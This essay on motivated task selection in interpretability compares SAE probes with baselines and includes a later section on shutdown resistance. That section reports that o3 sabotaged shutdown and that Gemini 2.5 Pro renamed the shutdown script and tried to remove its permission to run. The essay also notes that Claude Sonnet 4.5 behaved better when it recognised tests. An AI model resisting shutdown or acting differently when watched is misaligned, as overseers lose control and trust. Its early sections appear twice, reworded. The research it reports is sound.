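# Motivated task selection in interpretability research and how to avoid it

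## What interpretability research tests, and where the choice of task enters

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, or make use of, what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Motivated task selection, a weakness in how researchers test their techniques, means choosing the tasks for a test because they favour the technique. The problem is especially serious in interpretability because researchers have little besides tasks to test against. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't grade a technique by comparing its output with the truth. Instead, they measure how well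 it does on a task, and the result depends heavily on which task they choose.

### The tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long. These numbers are called activations. The activations for "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi?" differ from those for "How do I reset my wifi?", but a person would learn nothing from looking at the raw numbers.

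A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on requests labelled harmful or harmless and fits a logistic regression, p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The system flags a request when p is above a set threshold. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that contributed to Google's deployment of probes against cyberattack requests, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that AI agents increasingly rely on probes as runtime monitors.

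A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that rewrites a model's activations in a form meant to be readable. The first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero ones. Each position in the long list is called a latent. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on an OpenAI model and kept 64 of them active per token. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept a person could name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) encouraged this hope by extracting many readable latents from a one-layer model. But latents match concepts only roughly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a latent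 for mentions of living rooms that did not activate on the French translation.

To turn an SAE into a probe, researchers usually pick the latents whose average activity differs most between the harmful and harmless examples. They then fit the logistic regression on only those latents, perhaps 16 or 128 of them.

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour, whereas probes only read it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the model's activations while it runs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for that recognition, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

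Two more ideas, baselines and held-out data, come from ordinary machine learning. A baseline is the simpler or standard method that a new one has to beat. For an SAE probe, the obvious baseline is logistic regression on the raw activations, without the SAE. Unless researchers make that comparison, a detection rate of 95% doesn't show whether the SAE contributed anything. Held-out data are examples kept out of training, so that the score doesn't just measure memorization. Researchers normally fit the classifier on a training set, choose its settings on a validation set, and take the final score from a test set. Sometimes they make the test data out of distribution, meaning systematically different from the training data. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on harmful requests that used some jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get round a model's refusals)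 and tested them on requests that used others.

### One experiment and the choices inside it

Suppose a researcher has spent a year on SAEs and wants to show that a probe built on latents detects harmful requests better than logistic regression on raw activations. Nearly all of the experiment's design is still undecided.

The researcher first has to choose what her probe should detect. Instead of harmful requests, she could have chosen false answers or the sentiment of film reviews, where Tillman and Mossing found that their main SAE probe did worse than simpler ones when there were few labelled examples. She also has to choose what counts as a "harmful request". It could mean questions about bioweapons, questions about cyberattacks, or any harmful request disguised in a way that was absent from the training data. Smith and colleagues say they chose the last version because they wanted a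 measurable task that other people cared about and, within those limits, one where they thought SAEs "might have an edge". They reasoned that a probe based on a few clean concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

She then needs harmful and harmless examples, which usually come from different collections that differ in more than harm. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, every question was in the harmless set and the harmful set held only instructions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks. Whether she notices and removes such a shortcut can affect which method does best. The source of the test prompts can also affect this. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used the internals of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to classify prompts about bioweapons as harmful or harmless. Latents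 did best on the synthetic test prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on the set labelled "human".

She also has to choose which layer of the model and which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where their baselines did best, but she could instead search for the layer that best suits her latents. A probe can use the last token of a request, or take the highest value each number reaches across all the tokens, which researchers call max-pooling. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling improved SAE probes and made raw-activation probes worse. So if she max-pools for both methods, she gives her own an advantage, even though the comparison looks fair.

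The researcher also chooses what data to train the SAE on. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have them. It is therefore sensible for her to retrain on chat data, but doing so gives the SAE a round of improvement that the baseline doesn't get.

The choice of metric deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A common metric is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC needs no threshold, but a deployed monitor does, and setting one requires deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. These weights are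 judgements, and they determine the rankings. One of the sixteen classifiers in their main comparison had or tied for the lowest miss rate on four of the five sets of attacks, but it ranked second from last overall because it also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts. It would have looked like the best classifier if the paper had counted only missed attacks. Researchers can leave less room for such judgements by holding false alarms equal across methods, as *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) does.

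The choice of baselines, and the effort put into them, may matter most. Logistic regression on one token is the weakest plausible baseline here. She could also prompt the model to judge the request, fine-tune a dedicated classifier, or train an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that they left out fine-tuning, often the preferred method when labelled data exist, and that they spent little effort on their prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues' results show how much the comparison can affect the outcome. Their SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when all the probes read only the last token, on 19.6% when the SAE probes could pool over tokens and the baselines could not, and on 8.7% when the baselines had attention pooling too.

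Finally she decides what to publish. A paper confined to the datasets behind that 2.2% would not contain a single false number.

A researcher with only three defensible options each for the problem, the data, the place in the model, the metric and the rival to compare against can choose among 243 different experiments, all of which would fit under the same paper title.

### Three ways to end up with a favourable task

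People who complain about cherry-picked tasks tend to run together three different things our researcher might do.

A researcher might choose a task because it suits her method. Before seeing any results, she asks what latents should be good at and picks a problem where that would matter. Smith and colleagues say of their own position, "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". I don't think there is much wrong with this on its own, since it would be odd to test a method only on tasks it doesn't suit.

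## What interpretability research tests, and where the choice of task enters

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, or make use of, what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal with it. One weakness in how researchers test their techniques is motivated task selection, which means choosing tasks because they favour the technique. The problem is especially serious in this field because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't grade a technique by comparing its output with the truth. Instead, they measure how well it does on a task, and the result depends heavily on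 which task they choose.

### The tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, called activations. The activations for "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi?" differ from those for "How do I reset my wifi?", but a person would learn nothing from looking at the raw numbers.

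A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on requests labelled harmful or harmless and fits the logistic regression p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the sum into a probability. The system flags a request if p is above some threshold. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that contributed to Google's deployment of probes against cyberattack requests, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that AI agents increasingly rely on probes as runtime monitors.

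A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that rewrites a model's activations in a form meant to be readable. The first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the activations from the nonzero ones. Each position in the list is called a latent. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on an OpenAI model, with 64 active per token. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept a person could name. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, strengthened that hope by extracting many readable latents from a one-layer model. But the match between latents and concepts is rough. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found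 a latent for mentions of living rooms that did not activate at all on the French translation.

To turn an SAE into a probe, a researcher can pick the latents (perhaps 16 or 128) whose average activation differs most between the harmful and harmless examples, and fit the logistic regression on those alone.

Probes only read a model. Researchers can change its behaviour with a steering vector, a direction they add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model was good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for that recognition, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

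In machine learning, a baseline is the simpler or standard method that a new one has to beat. For an SAE probe, the obvious baseline is logistic regression on the raw activations. Without that comparison, a detection rate of 95% doesn't show whether the SAE contributed anything. Held-out data are examples kept out of training, so that a classifier can't score well on them just by memorizing its training examples. Researchers normally fit the classifier on a training set, choose its settings on a validation set, and take the final score from a test set. Sometimes they make the test data out of distribution, meaning systematically different from the training data. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on harmful requests that used some jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on requests that used others.

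### One experiment and the choices inside it

Suppose a researcher has spent a year on SAEs and wants to show that a probe built on latents detects harmful requests better than logistic regression on raw activations. That description leaves nearly every choice in the experiment open, though it sounds complete.

The first choice is what the probe should detect. The researcher could have chosen false answers, or the mood of film reviews, where Tillman and Mossing's main SAE probe did worse than simpler ones when there were few labelled examples. "Harmful requests" could also mean questions about bioweapons, questions about cyberattacks, or any harmful request disguised in a way that the training data didn't include. Smith and colleagues openly explain why they chose the last of these. They wanted a measurable task that other people cared about, and among such tasks they looked for one where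 they thought SAEs "might have an edge". They reasoned that a probe using a few clean concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The researcher then needs data. Harmful and harmless examples often come from different collections that differ in more than harm. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks. Whether she notices and removes such a shortcut can affect which method performs best. The source of the test prompts can also affect this. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to sort harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. Latents did best on synthetic test prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on the set labelled "human".

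The researcher also has to choose which layer and which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where their baselines did best, but she could instead choose the layer where her latents do best. A probe can read only the last token of a request, or it can take the highest value each of its inputs reaches across all the tokens, which is called max-pooling. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling improved SAE probes and made raw-activation probes worse. So if she max-pools for both methods, she gives her own an advantage even though she treats them the same way.

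The researcher also has to choose what data to train the SAE on. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have them. Retraining on chat data is therefore sensible, but it gives the SAE a round of improvement that the baseline doesn't get.

The choice of metric is easy to overlook. A common metric is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC conveniently needs no threshold, but a deployed monitor does, and setting one means deciding how many false alarms a missed attack is worth. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. These weights are judgements, and the rankings depend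 on them. One of the sixteen classifiers in their main comparison had or shared the lowest miss rate on four of the five sets of attacks, but it ranked second from last overall because it also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts. If the paper had counted only missed attacks, this classifier would have looked like the best. One way to limit researchers' discretion is to hold false alarms equal across methods, as *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) does.

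The choice of baselines and the effort put into them may matter most. Logistic regression on one token is easy to beat. She could also prompt the model to judge the request, fine-tune a dedicated classifier, or train an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that they left out fine-tuning, often the method of choice where labelled data exist, and that they spent little effort on their prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues' figures suggest how much the baseline can change a result. Their SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when all methods read only the last token, on 19.6% when the SAE probes could pool over tokens and the baseline could not, and on 8.7% when the baselines had attention pooling too. The last two figures come from a random 60 of their 113 datasets.

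Finally she decides what to publish. A paper confined to the datasets behind that 2.2% need not contain a single false number.

An interpretability researcher chooses a problem, a dataset, a part of the model, a metric and something to compare the result against. If each choice has three defensible options, there are 243 possible experiments, and the same paper title would fit all of them.

### Three ways to end up with a favourable task

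Complaints about cherry-picked tasks tend to run together three different things that the researcher might do.

A researcher might choose a task because it suits her method. Before seeing any results, she asks what SAE latents should be good at and picks a problem where that would matter. Smith and colleagues say of their own position, "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". Taken alone, there isn't much wrong with this. Google DeepMind advises teams to pick problems where they expect their skills to give them an advantage, provided they then try every applicable method, simplest first. Choosing this way also doesn't guarantee success, since the SAE probes in Smith and colleagues' experiment were outperformed on problems chosen to suit them. When a method does succeed on a hand-picked problem, the result doesn't show how often such problems come up.

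A researcher might also choose the task after seeing the results. Suppose she runs the comparison on twenty kinds of harmful request and finds that the latents do better on threats of violence but worse on nearly all the others. If she then writes a paper about detecting threats, the reader sees only the task where the latents won. Tillman and Mossing also reported on only two categories of restricted content, harassment and violence, but they picked them because they had relatively many positive examples, not because of which method won.

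A researcher might also choose a weak baseline, and this can happen at any stage. Sometimes the weakness is already known. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, so a researcher who wants to beat a linear probe could choose to test on such prompts. Long prompts are a reasonable test, because real users send them and a monitor that fails on them has a real fault, but the baseline should then be a better probe. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of those attacks, though at 22 times the training cost. In other cases the researcher creates the weakness herself, usually by tuning her own method for weeks and running the baseline once with default settings.

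The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Using a strong baseline doesn't address nineteen unreported comparisons, and writing down a plan in advance doesn't help if the plan specifies a weak baseline. A study can use strong baselines and report everything but still use a task chosen because it suits the method. The main remaining question is then how widely the result applies.

None of this requires dishonesty. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, researchers who tested SAE probes write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Wanting a result mostly affects where people look for mistakes. Smith and colleagues retrained their SAEs on chat data after disappointing early results, to make sure the comparison was fair. That was reasonable, and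 it was not enough to make the SAEs win, but a team whose method had won at the first attempt would have had less reason to check. A team's choices can also work against its own method. The same team used SAEs to find the stray question marks and other formatting cues, then removed them from the data for both methods, which they concede probably helped the linear probe.

"Motivated task selection" means choosing a task because it suits the method, choosing it after seeing the results, or choosing weak rival methods for comparison. "Motivated" describes a bias in the choice and doesn't imply bad faith. Whether this bias does much harm depends on why whole research programmes, and not just individuals, end up organised around one tool, and on how much evidence a success provides when it was picked out of many attempts. It also depends on what a task must be like for success on it to count,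 and which rival methods must be beaten. Researchers could commit to their tasks beforehand or let other people set them, but it isn't obvious how much either would help, or how much room it would leave for exploratory work in which nobody knows the right task until partway through.

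## Research that starts from a technique and research that starts from a problem

Whole research programmes can end up organised around one tool, and political scientists were debating this long before interpretability researchers had SAEs. Milan's *Method-driven versus problem-driven* (2014) quotes the definitions from Donald Green and Ian Shapiro's book *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). Research is problem-driven when people develop theories to explain something that happens in the world. It is method-driven when they develop a theory without reference to what it should explain, and only then look for things to apply it to.

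The definitions carry over to interpretability if "technique" replaces "theory". One team notices that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and asks how to stop that. Another team has a new kind of SAE and asks what it might be good for. Their papers can look alike, because both open with a problem and then present a method. The difference would show if a rival method solved the problem. The problem-driven team would adopt the rival method and move on to whatever was still unsolved, while the technique-driven team would keep its technique and look for another problem.

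Whether a project starts from a technique or a problem matters less than what a bad result would change. Smith and colleagues started from the method by Green and Shapiro's definition, since they picked their task partly to suit SAEs. But they used the task to find out whether SAEs deserved more effort, and when ordinary linear probes did better, they recommended linear probes for monitoring and cut back their work on SAEs.

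### An old complaint about hammers

In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan described the same habit in individual scientists and named it the law of the instrument. He compared them to a small boy who is given a hammer and soon decides that everything he meets needs hitting. Kaplan was mostly interested in how scientists word their problems, and in the passage that appears in *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011), he says it is no surprise when a scientist formulates a problem so that solving it requires the techniques he is good at. In his example of selecting trainee pilots, one psychologist will interview the candidates in depth, another will give them projective tests (which ask people to respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots), and another will run statistics on questionnaires.

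Rational choice theory explains politics by modelling people, often mathematically, as pursuing their goals consistently and efficiently. Green and Shapiro thought the field's theoretical sophistication had far exceeded its success in explaining real politics. Shapiro (2004), in *Problems, methods, and theories in the study of politics*, recalls their argument that method-driven research leads people to construct problems in self-serving ways and to misuse data. He wanted researchers to start with a problem in the world, study earlier attempts at it, and then define their task by what it would add. Critics answered that nobody sees a problem without some theory already in mind. Shapiro conceded this but, as Shapiro, Smith and Masoud explain in their *Introduction* to the same volume, he still saw a difference between choosing a subject for its own interest and choosing it as a chance to vindicate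 a pet theory.

Defenders of SAEs could borrow Johnson's (1996) reply to Green and Shapiro in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*. Johnson granted that rational choice theorists had tested their models too little, but argued that we can judge a research tradition only against a rival, and that Green and Shapiro had offered none. He also defended technical work with no immediate application. In the late 1960s, game theorists found a way to analyse previously intractable games in which players lack basic information about one another. Johnson argued that without this advance, political scientists could not have carried out the early-1990s studies of the US Congress that even Green and Shapiro found informative.

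Interpretability researchers can meet the demand to compare against a rival more easily than political scientists could, at least on tasks like classification, where a linear probe takes minutes to train. Johnson's point about delay is harder to answer. A tool that loses to simple baselines today might make something possible in twenty years. But the same argument would excuse any technique, so it doesn't help a researcher decide which tools to keep working on.

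### How a programme comes to depend on one tool

The dependence usually begins with skill. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, told Filan in a 2023 podcast interview that he continued with interpretability partly because his past experience made it "very natural and easy", though he also thought the work mattered for safety. A researcher can become dependent on a technique this way without bad judgement at any step. She learns the technique, which makes her next project easier with it than with anything else, and that project makes her better at it.

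Infrastructure has a similar effect on groups. Training good SAEs takes a lot of work and compute up front. The Google DeepMind team did this and released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models. After a release like that, a new experiment with SAEs takes little effort, while a problem that needs different tools looks like much more work. Some of this is sensible because, as Google DeepMind says, what counts as a simple method depends on what a team has already built.

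Then there is the question of how a team measures progress, and here SAEs have an unusual feature. Researchers train an SAE to make a quantity like this one small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

Here x is the model's original list of activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, z is the list of latents, S(z) is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (Some designs fix the number of active latents instead.) Researchers often compare SAEs on much the same quantities, by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. A new design counts as an improvement if it has less error at the same sparsity. Researchers can measure this from the start of a project without labelled data, and engineering work tends to improve it. A team can therefore keep improving the score for months without finding out whether anybody could use the SAE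 for anything.

Intellectual appeal adds to this. Google DeepMind's team says that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are strongly biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, and that this often leads to poor decisions. Part of the appeal was the team's belief, which it has since dropped, that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods which only study its inputs and outputs. It is also easy to forget when designing a complicated method that each extra layer of complexity adds more settings to tune and more places for bugs.

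Publication incentives probably matter too, though the evidence for them is thinner. A new SAE design with a better score is more obviously publishable than a finding that logistic regression was good enough. Smith and colleagues published their negative results as informal snippets that they didn't consider a good fit for a paper, which hints at this incentive, but Kantamneni and colleagues did turn a largely negative result about SAEs into a paper. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue that interpretability mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not new methods, and that researchers should judge work by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability. If they are right, researchers who keep producing new methods are responding to what their field currently rewards.

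### The sparse autoencoder programme at Google DeepMind

The Google DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on SAEs because it hoped they would give a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other jobs in interpretability easier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, Nanda says that for the first half of that year they had "some pretty mediocre metrics" of reconstruction and tried to do better on them. The team scaled SAEs up to frontier models without anything breaking, and some new designs had lower error at a given sparsity. But perfect reconstruction was out of reach, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Nanda doubts that he learned much in those six months.

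The team then began asking what it could do with an SAE, and in March 2025 announced that it was deprioritising SAE research. Smith and colleagues write that the team's own experiment on harmful requests was disheartening but not enough to justify the change alone. Other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering, and unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge). The few successes against clear baselines mostly came from niche settings with simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern that programmers use).

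Smith and colleagues accept that no single failure means much, since nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best. But they argue that the failures together count against SAEs, because if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers shouldn't find it so hard to come up with tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. Motivated task selection strengthens this argument. Many of the researchers looking for such tasks wanted SAEs to succeed and were free to pick favourable ones, so a shortage of successes is stronger evidence than it would be from a neutral search.

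In the announcement, the team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still expected to use them to debug mysterious behaviour. It recommended less work on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practice.

Google DeepMind's December 2025 retrospective says the team made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured itself on tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. Tasks showed that SAEs did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, SAEs helped researchers find that a model has internal representations of whether it knows facts about a person or thing. But SAEs lost to linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Reconstruction scores could not have shown this difference. The vector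 that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it. In 2024 the team would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

This is one team's account of its own past, in a document that recommends a new way of working, and no one can test whether a different approach in 2024 would have gone better. Some of the early engineering was probably necessary, since a crude SAE's failure would have been weak evidence about a good one. The team regrets going so long without a test that SAEs could fail, but it doesn't condemn starting from a tool, and it is still excited about SAE research that aims at a goal such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

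### Marks's case for starting from the tools

Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has defended choosing problems to fit the tools. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that an interpretability insight is real. His follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, is about where to find such problems. The argument has four premises:

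1. What matters in the end is how a model behaves. Most people would prefer an AI doctor that is 99% accurate to one that is 95% accurate but fully interpretable.
2. Standard machine learning is very good at fixing behaviour that people can observe. Researchers collect inputs, score the model's outputs, and train it until the scores are good.
3. This recipe needs suitable inputs and a reliable way to score outputs, and some problems structurally deny researchers one or the other.
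4. Interpretability can help with those problems, because it examines how a model reaches an output as well as the output itself.

Marks concludes that researchers who want to show that interpretability is useful should look for problems where data or oversight is structurally limited. He finds it odd to start from the tool, because people normally pick a problem and then build whatever tool solves it best, but he thinks it is appropriate here.

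People who want to understand neural networks for their own sake will reject the claim that only behaviour matters, so the argument is of little use to them. The claim is easier to accept in safety work. Marks suspects that people who say they care how a network works usually have in mind a case where the network eventually does something bad.

There is good evidence that standard methods work better on observable behaviour. When labelled examples of harmful requests were available, a plain classifier trained on them beat the SAE versions. But Google DeepMind cites a study in which SAEs seemed better for classifiers that detect personal information, although they did worse on English-only data. A probe that takes little compute can also be worth using even where a separately trained classifier would be more accurate. Marks mentions other applications that he finds compelling but can't fit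 into his framework, and he worries that he has overlooked a strong baseline for them.

One of Marks's examples of a structural limit on data and oversight is a classifier that has to tell professors from nurses, trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. Normal training produces a classifier for gender. Marks and his colleagues identified the concepts the classifier relied on, removed the unwanted ones, and got an accurate classifier of professions without using any biographies of male nurses. Such biographies are not hard to find, but the researchers imposed the shortage to imitate cases where the missing data really are unobtainable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to a case where the limit exists outside the laboratory. Training a model to behave the same way in tests and in real use requires tests that it mistakes for real use, and Google DeepMind notes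 that the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make such tests.

The last step of Marks's argument is the weakest, as he says himself, because the failure of standard training doesn't guarantee that interpretability will succeed. One encouraging result comes from Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues, who wanted to train a model to write insecure code without the general misbehaviour that such training tends to cause, and without changing the training data. They removed unwanted concepts from the activations during training, and the resulting models were up to ten times less misaligned than normally trained ones.

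The results on secrets are less encouraging for the tools. Marks lists extracting information that a model knows but won't reveal as a promising problem for interpretability. Yet Google DeepMind reports that the best method for it was a prefill attack, in which researchers force the model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. The attack needs no access to activations. Marks expects such methods to weaken as models become more capable and better at keeping secrets. That may well happen, but results on current models can't confirm it.

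Marks's strategy comes close to motivated task selection, since it directs researchers to problems where the usual rival methods are at a disadvantage. That is legitimate if the disadvantage would exist even for someone with no interest in interpretability. If an experiment's rules forbid collecting more data only because more data would let the baseline win, a success for interpretability shows much less. Marks's own team at Anthropic doesn't restrict itself to interpretability on these problems, so it would presumably use a rival method that solved one.

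### The simplest method first

Google DeepMind's compromise lets a team's tools influence which problem it chooses but not how it tries to solve it. Nanda describes the choice of problem as a series of filters. The team considers what might help artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) go well, and keeps the problems it considers essential to that. It then keeps those where interpretability researchers have an advantage over others, which might be experience in manipulating activations or just practice in working out why a model did something strange. Finally, it keeps the problems it can study on today's models.

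Once it has a problem, the team tries every method that might apply, starting with those that take the least effort. It suggests spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing, prefill attacks, and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It recommends developing a new method only if these fail, and then using them as baselines. It applies this even to problems that researchers chose because they thought only interpretability could solve them, since the researchers might be wrong and won't know unless they check. It makes an exception where other methods clearly can't apply.

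The rule does more to prevent a biased choice of method than a biased choice of problem. Researchers who have spent years on a tool judge for themselves where their advantage lies, and they may overrate problems that resemble their past work. But they will at least find out quickly if a prompt would have solved the problem.

### Models that resist being shut down

The team's main example of the rule concerns a result from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade had reported that some models, particularly OpenAI's o3, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This could have indicated a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the team investigated, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar simulated environment.

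The researchers told Gemini to run a command repeatedly to receive maths problems, and to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, a message warned that the next call would shut the machine down. If Gemini made that call, it could never submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's next action was to make the call, which was stricter than Palisade's measure of successful sabotage. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers warned it in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, it complied in 84%. In the other 16%, its actions included inspecting the shutdown script, renaming it, and trying to remove its permission to run.

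The team first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, because methods that look inside the model would have taken a lot of resources to apply. In the runs where Gemini had received the warning and still didn't comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the prompt hadn't made clear to Gemini which instruction took priority. The researchers tested the idea by stating in the prompt that the shutdown instruction overrode all the others. They also told Gemini to keep making the calls, because it sometimes stopped acting altogether as its way of accepting a shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% across 1,000 runs.

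| Version of the experiment (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 runs each) | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning and instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The clarified prompts also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs. The team then stopped, because the simple methods had answered its question. A team committed to SAEs might have searched Gemini for a "self-preservation" latent, and might well have found one it could label that way.

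The written reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers used the reasoning to form a prediction and tested it by changing the prompt. But no failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini also often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge, so it may never have believed the threat was real. One reader objected that the clarified prompt shows only that explicit instructions outweighed the model's reasons for avoiding shutdown, not that it had no such reasons. The team claims only that this environment provides little evidence of self-preservation, and leaves room for a mild preference.

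Palisade had also tried clarifying the instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. When Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts, which shows how much the exact wording mattered. According to Google DeepMind's later retrospective, Palisade then found that some Codex models, OpenAI's models for programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the DeepMind team's clarification. The team had no access to those models, so it could only speculate that models specialised in coding treat a shutdown script as another puzzle to solve. Clarifying the instructions was not enough for those models, so a researcher who can see their internals now has a good reason to try a more laborious method.

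## Choosing the task after seeing the results

Trying every method on one problem, as Google DeepMind advises, produces many results. So does trying one method on many problems, but the team then has to decide which problem to write about. If the results influence that decision, the team has selected its task after the fact. The researcher who ran her latents on twenty kinds of harmful request and then wrote a paper about threats did this in the most obvious way. Psychologists and statisticians described most of the less obvious ways before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model.

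### Presenting a late hypothesis as an early one

Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". In *HARKing* (1998), he defined it as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. His survey data suggested that some forms of HARKing were common, although many researchers considered them inappropriate. The post *The Costs of HARKing* compares the practice to a Texan who shoots at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes, and claims to be a good shot.

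*When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes three forms, and our researcher could commit any of them. She could write her introduction as though she had always meant to study threats. She could search the literature after the experiment for an argument that threats suit sparse methods, then present it as her original motivation. Or, if she had expected latents to win on all twenty kinds of request, she could leave out both that expectation and the kinds where they lost. Leaving out the losses does the most damage to a claim about a technique, because readers can't allow for results they haven't seen. If she reported all twenty results, readers could ignore her account of why she ran the tests.

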